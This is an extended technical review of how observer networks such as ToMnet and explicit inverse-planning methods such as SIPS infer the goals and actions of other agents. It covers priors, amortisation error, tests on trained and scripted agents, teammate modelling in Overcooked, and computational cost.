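The prior has the same effect as having already seen each action α times. With no observations, each action has a probability of 0.2 in every species. After one observed action, the probability of a repeat is (α + 1)/(5α + 1), which is 0.96 for α = 0.01 and 0.25 for α = 3. If the agent takes the same action five times in a row, the probabilities rise to 0.99 and 0.40.

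ToMnet's predictions matched these values closely with zero, one and five past observations. Seeing a single step to the left therefore almost settled one network's prediction but barely changed that of another with the same design, because they had trained on different agents. Rabinowitz and colleagues say the match is unsurprising given existing theory about such networks. The check is still useful because the later experiments with trained agents have no exact answer to compare with. It is also an easy test, since this direct comparison used agents that had repeated a single action, and five action counts summarise everything relevant about a random agent.

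### What a wrong prior costs

The researchers then tested each network on species it had not trained on. After the network had observed one action, they measured the divergence between the agent's true action probabilities and the predicted ones. Each network did best on its own species. Its errors on the others agreed with those of an exact Bayesian calculation that used the training species' α instead of the correct one, so the networks were doing the inference properly but with a prior that did not fit the new species.

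The size of such errors follows from the formula. Suppose an observer with the prior for α = 0.01 watches an agent from the species with α = 3. After one action it gives a repeat a probability of 0.96 and each other action 0.0095. The agent repeats its action only a quarter of the time, so the expected loss is

0.25 × (−ln 0.96) + 0.75 × (−ln 0.0095) ≈ 3.50 nats,

where a nat is the unit of surprise when the logarithm is natural. An observer with the right prior would have an expected loss of 1.60, and one that gave every action a probability of 0.2 would have 1.61. The wrong prior is therefore much worse than no prior at all. The table gives the exact expected losses after one observed action for each combination.

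| Observer's prior | Agents with α = 0.01 | Agents with α = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.01 | 0.21 | 3.50 |
| α = 3 | 1.40 | 1.60 |
| Equal mixture of the two | 0.57 | 1.86 |
| None (0.2 for every action) | 1.61 | 1.61 |

An observer does worse when it expects predictable agents and meets an erratic one than in the reverse case. It is confidently wrong, and more evidence corrects it only gradually. Its loss falls from 3.50 to about 2.6 after five observed actions and 2.0 after ten, the most that ToMnet received. Even after ten, a uniform guess would be better. An observer that expects erratic agents and meets a predictable one learns too slowly, but still does better than a uniform guess.

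Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained a ToMnet on both species together. It learned that policies tend to be either very predictable or quite erratic, and adjusted its inference to each agent it observed. After one action, an exact observer with this mixed prior gives a repeat a probability of 0.61, halfway between the 0.96 and 0.25 for the separate species, because a single action doesn't show which species the agent belongs to. If the second action matches the first, the probability that the agent comes from the predictable species rises from 0.5 to 0.79, and the predicted chance of a third identical action is 0.84. If the second action differs, the probability that the agent is from the predictable species drops to 0.05. Statisticians call this hierarchical inference, since the observer infers the kind of agent and the individual's policy at the same time.

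The mixed prior does worse on each species than the prior made for that species, but it avoids the loss of 3.50. This is a good reason to train observers on varied populations. However, a varied population helps only with the kinds of agent it includes, and an agent with a goal that no training agent had is a harder case.

### The sampled agents or the distribution behind them

The "training population" that serves as the prior could mean either the 1,000 particular agents the network trained on or the Dirichlet distribution their policies were drawn from. The proof supports the first reading, because the loss is an average over those 1,000 agents. An observer of new agents would predict better with the distribution as its prior.

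Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues studied this choice with a very similar task in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025). They drew a fixed number of mixtures of coloured balls from a Dirichlet distribution, one for each urn, and trained transformers to predict the next ball from an unidentified urn. They compared each transformer with a "memorising" Bayesian predictor, which considers only the urns used in training, and a "generalising" one, which considers every possible mixture. Transformers trained on few urns came to match the memorising predictor, and those trained on many urns matched the generalising one. Transformers trained on an intermediate number generalised early in training and memorised later, and wider networks memorised more.

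Wurgaft and colleagues explain the pattern as a trade-off. Memorising gives a lower loss on the training urns, but it requires a more complicated solution, which networks take longer to learn. This solution gets more complicated as the number of urns increases. A formula based on this trade-off, with only three fitted constants, predicted the transformers' outputs in the urn task with a rank correlation of 0.97.

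The experiments with random agents can't show which prior ToMnet learned. With 1,000 policies over five actions, the training agents cover the possibilities well enough that an observer that had memorised them would make nearly the same predictions as one that had learned the distribution they came from. Memorising is a greater risk in the experiments with trained agents, which used only 120 agents and 50 times as many training batches. An observer that had memorised those agents would treat a new one as a copy of whichever it resembled most, so it is important to test on held-out agents.

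### The amortisation gap

Even with the right prior, the network may approximate the posterior predictive badly. One measure of this error is the amortisation gap, which *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (2026) traces to work by Cremer and colleagues on another kind of network. For a single body of evidence, the gap is how much worse the network's answer is than the best answer of the same form, found by optimising for that evidence alone. A broader measure is the whole divergence from the posterior predictive, including any part that no network of that design could remove.

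The way a network pools evidence can by itself create a gap. *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* analyses a simple linear model in which an encoder that averages the embeddings of n observations loses information about how certain the prediction should be. The resulting gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n, or to 1/n² if the encoder also averages products of the features. In experiments, the measured exponents were −0.81 and −1.75. The result doesn't carry over directly to the averaged embeddings of the Overcooked observer, but it suggests a similar weakness there.

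Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, measured how closely networks that make predictions from tables of data in one pass approximate Bayesian inference. These networks train on millions of artificial data sets, much as ToMnet trains on many agents. The researchers compared them with a slow sampling method that approximates the exact posterior, running 24 separate chains for each task. The sampling method was slightly better, mainly on data sets of a size that was rare in training.

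This concentration follows from the loss, which weights each piece of evidence by its frequency P(D). If a piece of evidence appears once in 10,000 examples, a prediction 10 nats worse than the exact one adds only 0.001 nats to the average loss. A network can therefore score well on average and still make serious errors about unusual agents, which are often the ones an observer most needs to get right.

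Hülskamp and colleagues trained several networks separately and compared their predictions, a partial test that needs no exact answer. Where the networks disagree, at least some of them must be wrong about the posterior predictive. More training data removed most of the error due to limited data, but the disagreement levelled off. For one design, it fell only from 9.1 to 7.6 per cent of predictions over the later part of the range. Averaging the networks' predictions improved them at every size tested. The same could easily be done with several ToMnets, although it would not reveal errors that all the networks share.

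*Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning* (Jha, Le and colleagues, 2023) compared a ToMnet with exact inference on a task that involves inferring goals. In the simulation, Alice wants to put two particular blocks together, and Bob either helps or hinders her. The observer has to infer Bob's intention, which depends on what Bob thinks Alice wants. Exact inference checks all 90 combinations of goals. A ToMnet trained to predict Bob's intention directly did poorly by comparison. The paper's own method uses a network only to suggest likely goals for Alice, then reweights the suggestions with a model of planning. The network's top suggestion was right only about 17 per cent of the time, but with six suggestions the method was about as accurate as exact inference. The comparison favours explicit inference, because the same planner generated the agents' behaviour.

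### Inputs unlike any in training

If some evidence D never occurs in training, P(D) is zero and its term drops out of the loss, so the network's prediction for that evidence has no effect on the loss. The prediction then depends on how the network's architecture extends the patterns it has learned, and the proof guarantees nothing about it.

Exact Bayesian inference applies the same update at every step, so it works on sequences of any length. Trained networks often depart from it on sequences longer than those they were trained on. Mikulik and colleagues trained their networks on sequences of 20 observations, and the predictions held up for 30. But *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) found that all the architectures it tested got worse beyond the training length.

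A network with the wrong prior can also receive inputs unlike any in its training data. In the species with α = 0.01, the chance that five observed actions are all different is about 1 in 110 million. ToMnet trained on 640,000 examples of these agents, so its training data almost certainly included no such case. In the species with α = 3, the chance is about 1 in 48. Exact inference with the wrong prior still gives each action a probability of 0.2 in this case, which happens to be right, but the network has to extrapolate.

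*Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* (2025) distinguishes a misspecified model, which doesn't match the real source of the data, from a simulation gap, where the training sample doesn't cover the data the network later encounters. A gap can arise even when the model is correct. For an observer network, choosing the right distribution of agents isn't enough if the training sample leaves out the rarer agents.

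ToMnet's action head always outputs five probabilities that add up to 1, even for an agent unlike any in training, so the output doesn't show that the agent is unfamiliar. Exact Bayesian inference doesn't flag unfamiliar agents by itself either. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) notes that Bayes-optimal agents act in new situations as if the uncertainty were known, and proposes training methods that make agents respond to their own lack of knowledge. A simpler precaution is to check whether a new agent's embedding lies far from those of the training agents. The software for amortised inference described in *BayesFlow 2* (Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues, 2026) includes this kind of check.

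### Which errors inverse planning shares

Inverse planning can also have a wrong prior or wrong assumptions about behaviour. In the line example, an observer that assumes too high a β becomes too sure of the goal after a single step. An observer network gets this error from its training population, while inverse planning gets it from its model, which a person can at least read and correct.

Exact inverse planning has no amortisation gap. Versions that rely on sampling make approximation errors, but the observer can reduce them by using more computation on the agent it is observing. A network's amortisation gap remains until someone retrains the network or adds a correction like the one Jha and colleagues used.

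Amortised networks and inverse planning differ most on unfamiliar inputs. Kühmichel and colleagues note that a conventional sampling method, once it has converged, returns the posterior for the assumed model, even if that model describes reality badly. An amortised network's output on unfamiliar data may not correspond to a Bayesian update of any model. Inverse planning is like the conventional method because it plans again for a new maze and computes a posterior from its stated assumptions.

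The two earlier changes to the line example each reveal a weakness in one of the methods. Moving goal B to −5 gives the network a layout it never trained on, and when the agents habitually step right first, inverse planning uses the wrong model of the agent.

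## Tests on planning agents and on agents trained by reinforcement learning

ToMnet closely matched the exact Bayesian answer for agents that act at random, but those agents have no goals, so the result doesn't show how well ToMnet predicts agents that have them. In 2018, Rabinowitz and colleagues went on to test it on scripted agents that plan perfectly, and then on agents trained by reinforcement learning. Researchers have since put observer networks into teams of trained agents and tried to predict agents in harder games.

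### Agents that plan by value iteration

The scripted agents saw the whole maze and planned by value iteration. This algorithm gives every square a value and updates it from the values of neighbouring squares until the values stop changing. The agent then moves towards the highest value. Each agent had its own rewards for the four objects, and lost 0.01 for every move and 0.05 for walking into a wall. The researchers drew the object rewards from a Dirichlet distribution with α = 0.01, the setting that had given most random agents a single favourite action. Here it gave nearly every agent a single favourite object, worth close to 1, and made the other three worth almost nothing, so there were in effect four possible goals. A detour of 20 squares reduced an agent's total reward by only 0.2, so it would walk round any other object to reach its favourite.

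In the first experiment, ToMnet received one complete episode of an agent's behaviour and then predicted what the same agent would do from the start of a new maze. Its predictions of the next action, the object consumed and the squares visited resembled what the agents did, although the comparison is only qualitative.

ToMnet received much less evidence in the second experiment. It saw up to ten snapshots, each showing one moment in a different maze and the action the agent took. With more snapshots, it gave a higher probability to the agent's actual next action. A single step is weak evidence about a goal, but steps from different mazes add up quickly. If an agent steps left, its favourite object is probably on its left, but about half of the other objects will also be there by chance. The objects are in new places in each maze, so each snapshot rules out roughly half of the remaining wrong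 candidates. A given wrong object would fit all ten snapshots only about once in 1,000 cases.

Even with no snapshots, ToMnet predicted actions better than chance. All the agents in this population move away from corners, for example, and an agent that can reach only one object will consume it.

A character embedding of two numbers was enough to separate these agents by preferred object. The embeddings of agents that ToMnet had not yet observed were all in the centre of the plot. The same grouping appeared when the network's only task was to predict the next action, so a network can learn to represent goals without being trained to predict them. But this was a favourable case, because the agents differed only in their rewards, so anything that helped to tell them apart was information about their goals.

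In the third experiment, mentioned earlier, a fifth of the agents were penalised 0.5 per move and generally took the nearest object. An observer therefore has to work out an agent's preference and its movement penalty together. An agent that walks past nearer objects to reach a distant orange one must be an ordinary agent that prefers orange. After seeing an episode like this, ToMnet predicted that the agent would go for orange from any starting square.

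An agent that takes the nearest object could be of either kind. An ordinary agent's favourite happens to be the nearest of the four objects about a quarter of the time, while an agent with the high cost takes the nearest one almost always. Bayes' rule therefore gives the high-cost explanation a probability of roughly

0.2 × 1 / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 0.5.

After such an episode, ToMnet appropriately assigned a lower probability to the agent seeking the same object again, and predicted that the agent would generally take one nearby.

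With four goals and two possible penalties for moving, exact inverse planning would have taken little computation and could have served as a benchmark for all three experiments. Rabinowitz and colleagues made an exact comparison only for the random agents. The experiments with planners show that ToMnet's predictions are sensible, but not how much less accurate they are than those of exact inverse planning.

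### Three species of trained agent

The trained agents had a harder task. Their mazes contained a subgoal worth a reward of 1. To earn the maximum, an agent had to reach the subgoal and then consume its preferred object, which was worth another 1. Consuming any other object ended the episode and earned nothing. Each agent trained for more than 100 million steps.

The agents belonged to three species. Blind agents received only their own last action and reward, but they had a memory. Agents of the second species could see the five-by-five block of squares around them but had no memory, so their actions depended only on what was in view. The third species had both sight and memory. ToMnet had to infer an agent's species from its past episodes. For a new maze, it then predicted that blind agents would keep going until they hit a wall and then turn, that sighted agents without memory would consume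 objects as they came across them, and that agents with sight and memory would explore the interior and look for the subgoal.

The table gives the average losses on the 120 held-out agents. For the last column, the researchers shuffled the embeddings within each batch, so ToMnet made its predictions for one agent using another agent's embeddings.

| Prediction | Neither embedding | Both embeddings | Both, shuffled |
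|---|---|---|---|
| Next action | 1.12 | 0.73 | 2.02 |
| Objects consumed | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.77 |
| Squares visited | 2.53 | 2.04 | 3.31 |

An action loss of 0.73 means that ToMnet assigned a geometric average probability of 0.48 to the action the agent took. Without the embeddings it assigned 0.33, and an even guess among the five actions would give 0.2. Some of the remaining loss arises because the agents choose their actions partly at random. Without knowing how much, one can't say how close ToMnet came to the best possible prediction.

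ToMnet evidently relied on what it had recorded about each agent, because its action loss rose to 2.02 when it was given another agent's embeddings. That is worse than the 1.61 it would get by giving every action equal probability. The shuffled embeddings therefore help rule out the possibility that adding the character net and the mental state net improved ToMnet's predictions only by making the network bigger.

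The control doesn't show what that information was. Using a sighted agent's embedding to predict a blind agent's actions would make the predictions worse even if the network had learned nothing about either agent's preferences. Shuffling one embedding at a time is more informative. Using another agent's mental state embedding raised the action loss from 0.73 to 1.20, but the consumption loss only from 0.14 to 0.23. Using another agent's character embedding raised the losses to 1.69 and 0.78. The current episode therefore mattered mainly for predicting the agent's next steps, while the past episodes mattered a great deal for both predictions.

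### The wall followers

When Rabinowitz and colleagues plotted the character embeddings from the version of ToMnet with the information bottleneck, the sighted agents without memory unexpectedly fell into two clusters. To find out what separated them, the researchers gave the prediction net the centre of each cluster and mapped the actions it predicted across a maze. Agents in one cluster explored anticlockwise and those in the other explored clockwise. The agents had learned to follow either the right-hand or the left-hand wall, which are the two classic ways to get around a maze without memory.

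The reward favours neither side, so presumably each training run settled on one by chance. An inverse planner that assumes Boltzmann-rational agents cannot represent such a habit, so it would have to treat the extra steps along the wall as mistakes or, worse, as evidence about the goal. The same problem appears in the line example, where all the agents step right before heading for either goal, and the wall followers show that it arises in practice.

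ToMnet has an advantage over a hand-built model because nobody had to describe the habit in advance, though people did have to interpret the clusters afterwards. Its training population presumably included plenty of wall followers of both kinds, so the result doesn't show whether it would detect a habit that was absent from its training data.

### False beliefs

An agent with memory can act on outdated information about the maze. To create such cases, Rabinowitz and colleagues made the four ordinary objects swap places, with probability 0.1, when an agent reached the subgoal. An agent that saw the swap could change course, while one that didn't carried on as before, at least until it came across the change. This resembles the Sally-Anne test from child psychology, in which a child sees Sally leave an object in one place, sees Anne move it while Sally is away, and has to say where Sally will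 look for it.

ToMnet trained on 40 sighted agents with memory and made predictions for 40 others. Its input included the whole maze and every swap, so it would have failed if it had treated the agents as having the same information. It correctly predicted that a swap within an agent's view, up to two squares away, would affect the next action much more than a distant one. It located the boundary less exactly, and predicted that distant swaps would have some effect when they had none. When agents saw blocks of different sizes, it estimated from past episodes how far each could see, but barely distinguished 7-by-7 vision from 9-by-9.

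The results were much the same when ToMnet's training data contained no swaps. Rabinowitz and colleagues conclude that an implicit grasp of false beliefs can arise just from observing competent agents that see only part of their environment. A more modest explanation is that an agent's next step usually depends on what is close to it. A network that has learned to give little weight to distant objects will also respond little to a distant swap, whether or not it represents where the agent believes the object to be. Under either explanation, ToMnet handled an event missing from its training data, although the agents were of a familiar kind.

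### What "held out" meant

How much the held-out losses prove depends on how the test agents differed from the training agents. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained networks in groups of 33 runs that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines an agent's starting weights and the chance events in its training. They kept the best 20 networks from each group and randomly assigned ten to ToMnet's training population and ten to the test set. They made four agents from each network by swapping colours, so the 120 test agents came from only 30 networks. The test agents also had the same designs, rewards and kinds of maze as the training agents.

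ToMnet did about equally well on the agents it had trained on and on held-out ones. With both embeddings, its action loss was 0.72 on the training agents and 0.73 on the held-out ones, and its consumption loss was lower on the held-out ones, at 0.14 against 0.16. This may mean that ToMnet didn't just memorise the training agents, or that different seeds produce such similar agents that a memorised one is a good guide to a new one. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

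Swapping the colours also made the agents' behaviour unusually uniform across goals, since the copy of a network that prefers pink pursues it exactly as another copy pursues blue. Agents trained separately for each colour might have developed different habits. More importantly, the experiment included no novel goals, because all four preferences occurred in the training population. No test agent had the goal of avoiding an object, collecting two objects in a particular order or staying in a corner.

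The test set also contained few badly trained agents, because agents were selected by their returns for that set too. An agent with a misgeneralised goal, like those in CoinRun, could have passed this selection. But the test mazes resembled the agents' training mazes, so they would not have revealed the difference between its goal and the intended one.

*Learning mental states estimation through self-observation* (2024) tested an observer on planning agents of varying competence. The observer learned from behaviour like its own and then predicted the targets of other agents. The agents' planner tracked an uncertain world using a limited number of samples, and fewer samples made their beliefs less precise. The observer's accuracy remained good overall but fell as the agents became less like it, for example when they had at most five samples.

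### Observers inside a team

ToMnet observes a single agent from outside. In ToMCAT, a system by Sequeira and colleagues, the observer network belongs to one of two players who make and serve soup together in the game Overcooked. The network must make its predictions about the teammate from what its own player can see, and the teammate's behaviour depends partly on what that player does.

The researchers trained agents with seven reward profiles: the cook described earlier, a server, two kinds of helper, a follower that loses points for being far from the other player, an agent rewarded only when the team delivers a soup, and an agent with no reward. This population is more varied than ToMnet's, and the last profile gives the observer practice with an agent that has no goal. The researchers trained a pair of policies for each of the 21 combinations of two different profiles and recorded 1,000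 games per pair. The observer needed only about 40 steps from one earlier game and the last ten steps of the current one to reach its best accuracy in predicting a teammate's next action.

A second network, a diffusion model, used the observer's embeddings to plan its own player's moves. The table shows the average points per 200-step game when this player joined one of the trained agents. Each average is from 500 games and has a margin of error between 1.8 and 2.9 points.

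| Information given to the planner | Past games of the teammate available | No past games |
|---|---|---|
| Neither profile nor embeddings | 10.9 | 10.6 |
| The player's own profile | 14.2 | 14.2 |
| Own profile and the observer's embeddings | 23.5 | 12.5 |

With four past games of the teammate, the embeddings raised the player's score by 9 points over what it achieved with its own profile alone. The score was still far below the 42.0 points of two agents that had trained together. Without past games, the observer had to build its character embedding from the first 100 steps of the current game, and the advantage disappeared. One likely reason is that the observer had always received four past games in training. Another is that the player may already have coordinated badly by the time the observer had learned enough about the teammate.

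The teammates that Sequeira and colleagues call unknown in the second condition used the same trained policies that had produced the observer's training data. They were unknown only in that the observer had no earlier games to go on. ToMnet's test agents, by contrast, came from separate training runs. The near-certain identification of a teammate's reward settings, reported earlier, therefore applies to familiar policies. The experiments don't establish whether ToMCAT would recognise a cook from a new training run, let alone a teammate with a new profile.

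*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* used held-out partners that differed more from those in training. Each of its ten training partners and ten held-out partners came from a separate run with its own random additions to the usual reward. The held-out partners therefore followed different strategies from the training partners, although the same random process produced both groups.

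The method first groups the training partners by how well they play with one another's original teammates, on the assumption that partners who can exchange teammates without losing points have similar strategies. For each group, it then trains a specialist policy to cooperate with the partners and a recurrent observer network to predict their intentions. It also trains a general observer on all the groups together. During a game, the method adds up the divergences between each group observer's predictions and the general observer's over time, and chooses the specialist for the group with the smallest total.

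The researchers compared the specialists with a single policy trained to cooperate with all ten partners. The specialists did at least as well in six of seven layouts when the players could see the whole kitchen, and in all seven when they could see only part of it. In the hardest layout, the researchers also varied the number of training partners from 5 to 75 and tested both methods with 25 held-out partners. Both methods improved with more training partners, but the specialists improved more.

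These scores measure teamwork, and a team can do well even if the observer is wrong about its partner's intentions. The researchers also checked how often each method chose the same action as the teammate the held-out partner had trained with. Their method beat most of its rivals on this measure, but not the one that chose among specialists by an explicit Bayesian update. Replacing the 44 intentions with the game's six basic actions lowered the average score only slightly, so the detailed list of goals contributed little. The method always selects the nearest group, so it assigns a specialist even to a partner unlike any of the groups and doesn't indicate that the fit is poor.

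### New partners in new kitchens

In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) changed the kitchen as well as the partner. They built the observer into the agent. The agent has a memory of the game so far, and an extra module uses this memory and the agent's chosen action to predict the next state. That state depends partly on the partner's move, so the module can't predict it well without also predicting that move.

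They trained the agent with six partners in randomly generated kitchens, and kept two other partners and the five standard Overcooked kitchens for testing. For each training partner, they also included copies saved early, midway and late in its training. The early copies play badly, so this population includes the sort of agent that Rabinowitz and colleagues removed from theirs.

The researchers recruited 73 people to play with the agent in two of the standard kitchens. The agent predicted their movements better than chance, even though both the partners and the kitchens were new to it. Better players were easier to predict. The agent also scored higher with people than five rival methods did. In games between independently trained agents, removing the prediction module clearly lowered the score.

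Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the agent's memory contained information about a partner's skill. They trained a linear classifier, which can only take a weighted sum of the numbers in the memory, to identify whether the partner was an early, middle or late copy. Its accuracy was above chance and rose as the game went on. In games with people, it put those with the most Overcooked experience in the late group on average, though the relationship was loose. The agent also adjusted its behaviour to its partner's skill. In one situation, it put its onion in the nearest pot if its partner was well trained, but with a less trained partner it usually chose another pot, where its onion would complete a soup.

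An agent that had trained only with itself and had no prediction module showed no comparable information about skill. That comparison changes both the training partners and the module, so it doesn't establish that the module was responsible. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) also looked for traits such as speed and competence in the memories of Overcooked agents. It concludes that agents with memory can learn to model their partners, but only when it matters. Varied partners and a good reason to adapt to them may therefore explain part of the effect that Zhang and colleagues attribute to prediction.

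None of this amounts to inferring an unfamiliar goal. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the memory represents a partner's general level of skill rather than its specific intentions. Their trained partners differed in habits and abilities but all had the same reward, so the agent got no practice in telling apart partners with different goals.

### Harder games, familiar agents

Some tests use much richer environments but only test the predictor on agents it saw in training. Doering and colleagues used a campus map far larger than any of these mazes and kitchens, but its walkers are scripted, and the same 100 appear in training and testing. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) used trained agents but fitted a separate predictor to each one.

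The agents played Sokoban, in which the player has to push four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. The predictor had to name the agent's next five actions, and an answer counted only if all five were right. After training on 50,000 steps of an agent's play, a predictor that received only the current state and action succeeded 40 per cent of the time for MuZero, an agent that searches through possible futures before each move. If the errors were independent, the predictor would have been right about each action roughly 83 per cent of the time.

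When the predictor also received the plan that MuZero had explored most, its success rate rose to 87 per cent, or about 97 per cent per action. The predictor had already been trained on this agent's play, so the improvement came from seeing the agent's plan for the particular level rather than from learning what kind of agent it was. Such a plan is hard to work out from outside.

Two of the other agents had no explicit plan, and for these the activations inside the network moderately improved the action predictions. The activations didn't help to predict whether the agent would step on a randomly chosen blue square, probably because the square had no effect on its reward and the agent had little reason to represent it. Running the agent's policy in a learned simulation of the game gave better action predictions than using either the activations or explicit plans. But when Chung and colleagues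 deliberately made the simulation less accurate, the predictions based on it generally worsened more than those based on plans. Both methods require access to the agent's internals or its policy, which an observer like ToMnet doesn't need.

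## Computing cost: paying once in training or at every inference

Rabinowitz and colleagues chose a network partly for speed, but their paper gives no timings for ToMnet or for an explicit method on the same mazes. Evidence about the size of the advantage has to come from other experiments. The advantage depends heavily on which explicit method is used for comparison and on whether the agents already exist.

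### Where the computation goes

Inverse planning does most of its work while it observes an agent. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, give the cost of exact inference as proportional to

G × B × T,

where G is the number of candidate goals, B is the most search the planner may do at each step and T is the number of observed steps. With 800 goals, a budget of 100 search steps and ten observed actions, that comes to 800,000 search steps. If the observer samples hypotheses instead of going through every goal, the number of samples takes the place of G.

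Measured times follow the formula closely. *Fact Probability Vector Based Goal Recognition* (2024) reports average times on standard planning problems for a 2009 method by Ramírez and Geffner, which uses a planner to test each goal. The method took 27 seconds with 5 candidate goals and 10 observed actions, 54 seconds with 10 goals and 10 actions, and 544 seconds with 10 goals and 100 actions. In each case, it took about 0.54 seconds per goal for each observed action.

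Most of the computation for an observer network goes into producing and recording the agents and training the network. After that, each query takes a single pass through the network, and the computation it needs doesn't depend on how many goals the agent might have.

Training the agents that ToMnet observed probably took by far the most computation. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained 660 agents, each for more than 100 million steps on 16 processors, for a total of over 66 billion steps. Each observer needed only some of these agents. The experiment with three species used three groups of 33 training runs, or about 10 billion steps. Without the colour swaps, the same population would have required four times as many runs.

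Recording the agents took less computation. Even with fresh episodes for every training example, ToMnet's 2 million batches would have needed at most about 8 billion steps, and running a finished policy takes much less computation than training one. Scripted agents don't need to be trained.

### Sequential Inverse Plan Search

Explicit methods have also become much faster. In 2020, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built the Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS) algorithm on their model of agents that plan only a little way ahead.

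SIPS keeps a collection of hypotheses, called particles. Each particle consists of a goal and the part of a plan that the agent may have made so far. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Create ten particles for each candidate goal, with empty plans.
2. When a new observation arrives, check whether each particle's plan already covers the current step. If it does, read off the next action. If it doesn't, run a short search towards the particle's goal and add the resulting partial plan.
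3. Multiply each particle's weight by the probability of the observation if that particle were correct.
4. If a few particles hold most of the weight, discard light particles and duplicate heavy ones.
5. Take each goal's share of the total weight as its probability.

Most of the saving comes from step 2. A plan that still matches the agent's behaviour needs no new computation, so only a few particles require a search at a time. The searches are also short, exploring 38 states on average. SIPS randomises the length of each search and, to some extent, which states it explores, to represent an agent that plans imperfectly.

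Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. Their version of the standard method infers goals by inverse planning, assumes Boltzmann-rational agents, and computes action values for every goal in advance. In the taxi task, a driver takes a passenger across a small grid. The gem task has locked doors and keys, the block task involves spelling a word with lettered blocks, and the intrusion task involves attacking up to ten servers. The table's last column shows how often the true goal ranked first after three-quarters of the agent's actions.

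| Task and number of goals | Method | Start-up (s) | Each further step (s) | Average per step (s) | True goal first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, 3 | SIPS | 13.0 | 1.80 | 2.55 | 67 |
| Taxi, 3 | Standard | 2.2 | under 0.01 | 0.16 | 92 |
| Gems, 3 | SIPS | 3.3 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 74 |
| Gems, 3 | Standard | 3,326 | 0.12 | 154 | 33 |
| Blocks, 5 | SIPS | 20.8 | 2.46 | 4.15 | 91 |
| Blocks, 5 | Standard | 687 | 0.27 | 63.6 | 56 |
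| Intrusion, 20 | SIPS | 375 | 6.60 | 28.0 | 87 |
| Intrusion, 20 | Standard | 18,038 | 0.75 | 1,069 | 5 |

The standard method was faster and more accurate in the taxi task, which has only 125 states. In the gem and intrusion tasks, it did no better than chance because its action values were still far from correct after 250,000 updates. These two comparisons show that the standard method was impractical, but not how much faster SIPS reaches an equally good answer.

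The times are also not directly comparable, because SIPS ran in Julia on a 1.9 GHz processor and the standard method ran in Python on a 2.9 GHz one. The number of states visited is a fairer measure, and SIPS still did better, visiting about 2,100 in the gem task against 250,000 for the standard method.

A better test of the trade-off compares SIPS with a method based on Ramírez and Geffner's later work, run on the same machine. This method computes a new best plan for every goal at every step. It took between 2 and 12 times as long per step as SIPS, but by the three-quarter point it ranked the true goal first in every case, except on suboptimal paths in the gem task, where it did so 83 per cent of the time. SIPS was therefore faster but somewhat less accurate. However, the slower method assumes that the agent can always reach its goal, so it fails when an agent has wasted a key it needed.

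SIPS can handle such failures, but only with an extra step that replaces poor particles with new goals or plans. This step requires more planning, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues left it out of the timed experiments. Using SIPS to look for agents that plan badly should therefore take longer than the times in the table.

### Later explicit methods

The 2024 version of SIPS can handle long lists of possible goals. In its block task, the goal could be any English word spelled with the available letters, which gave 145 to 807 candidates. After each action, a simple model of letter sequences generates a few words that would complete what the agent has stacked so far, and inverse planning then checks whether the agent's actions make sense for those words.

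On a laptop, exact inference over all the words took 7.3 seconds per action and gave the true word an average probability of 0.15. The new version took 0.08 seconds with two particles and gave it 0.18, but its answers were less consistent, with a standard deviation between runs of 0.22. Using 50 particles reduced this to 0.05 but took 0.95 seconds. The letter model on its own took less than a millisecond with two particles and averaged 0.15, about the same as exact inference in this setting. A more thorough search raised the average for exact inference to 0.19 but took 38 seconds per action. Jha and colleagues, whose network suggests goals to a planner, had found a similar reduction in the number of hypotheses.

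*Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023) speeds up a different problem, inferring an agent's goal from a single snapshot. This requires considering how the agent got there as well as where it is going. An earlier method simulated whole journeys and threw away those that missed the observed position. It needed more than 300,000 of them per goal in a seven-by-seven maze. The 2023 method instead traces paths backwards from the observed position, much as graphics software traces light back from the camera, and gets comparable results with ten samples per goal. Its planner also searches backwards from the goal, so it can reuse most of the distances it has already computed.

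An observer can also avoid most of the planning by scoring each goal according to the landmarks the agent has reached. A landmark is a fact that must become true at some point in every plan for a goal, such as having the key to a locked room. In *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (2019), this method took at most about 0.7 seconds, including the time to find the landmarks, while Ramírez and Geffner's two methods took up to about 25 and 1,200 seconds. But a landmark score is a heuristic, and it lacks the explicit model of action probabilities that inverse planning uses.

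### Timings of a learned goal recogniser

Chiari, Gerevini and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Recognition as a Deep Learning Task*, directly compared a trained network with a landmark method. Their network, GRNet, receives only the names of some of the actions in a plan. It scores every possible fact, such as "block F is on block C", by how likely it is to be part of the goal. The system then adds up the scores of the facts in each candidate goal and chooses the goal with the highest total.

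Across six planning domains, including block stacking and parcel delivery, GRNet averaged 0.06 seconds per query and the landmark method averaged 1.16. GRNet was 16 to 29 times as fast, depending on the domain. It was also more accurate in every domain. Given 30 per cent of a plan's actions, it identified 53 to 77 per cent of goals, against 39 to 69 per cent for the landmark method. This is good evidence that a learned recogniser can be faster without losing accuracy, at least on plans like those it trained on. But the plans came from planning software, so the result doesn't cover agents trained by reinforcement learning.

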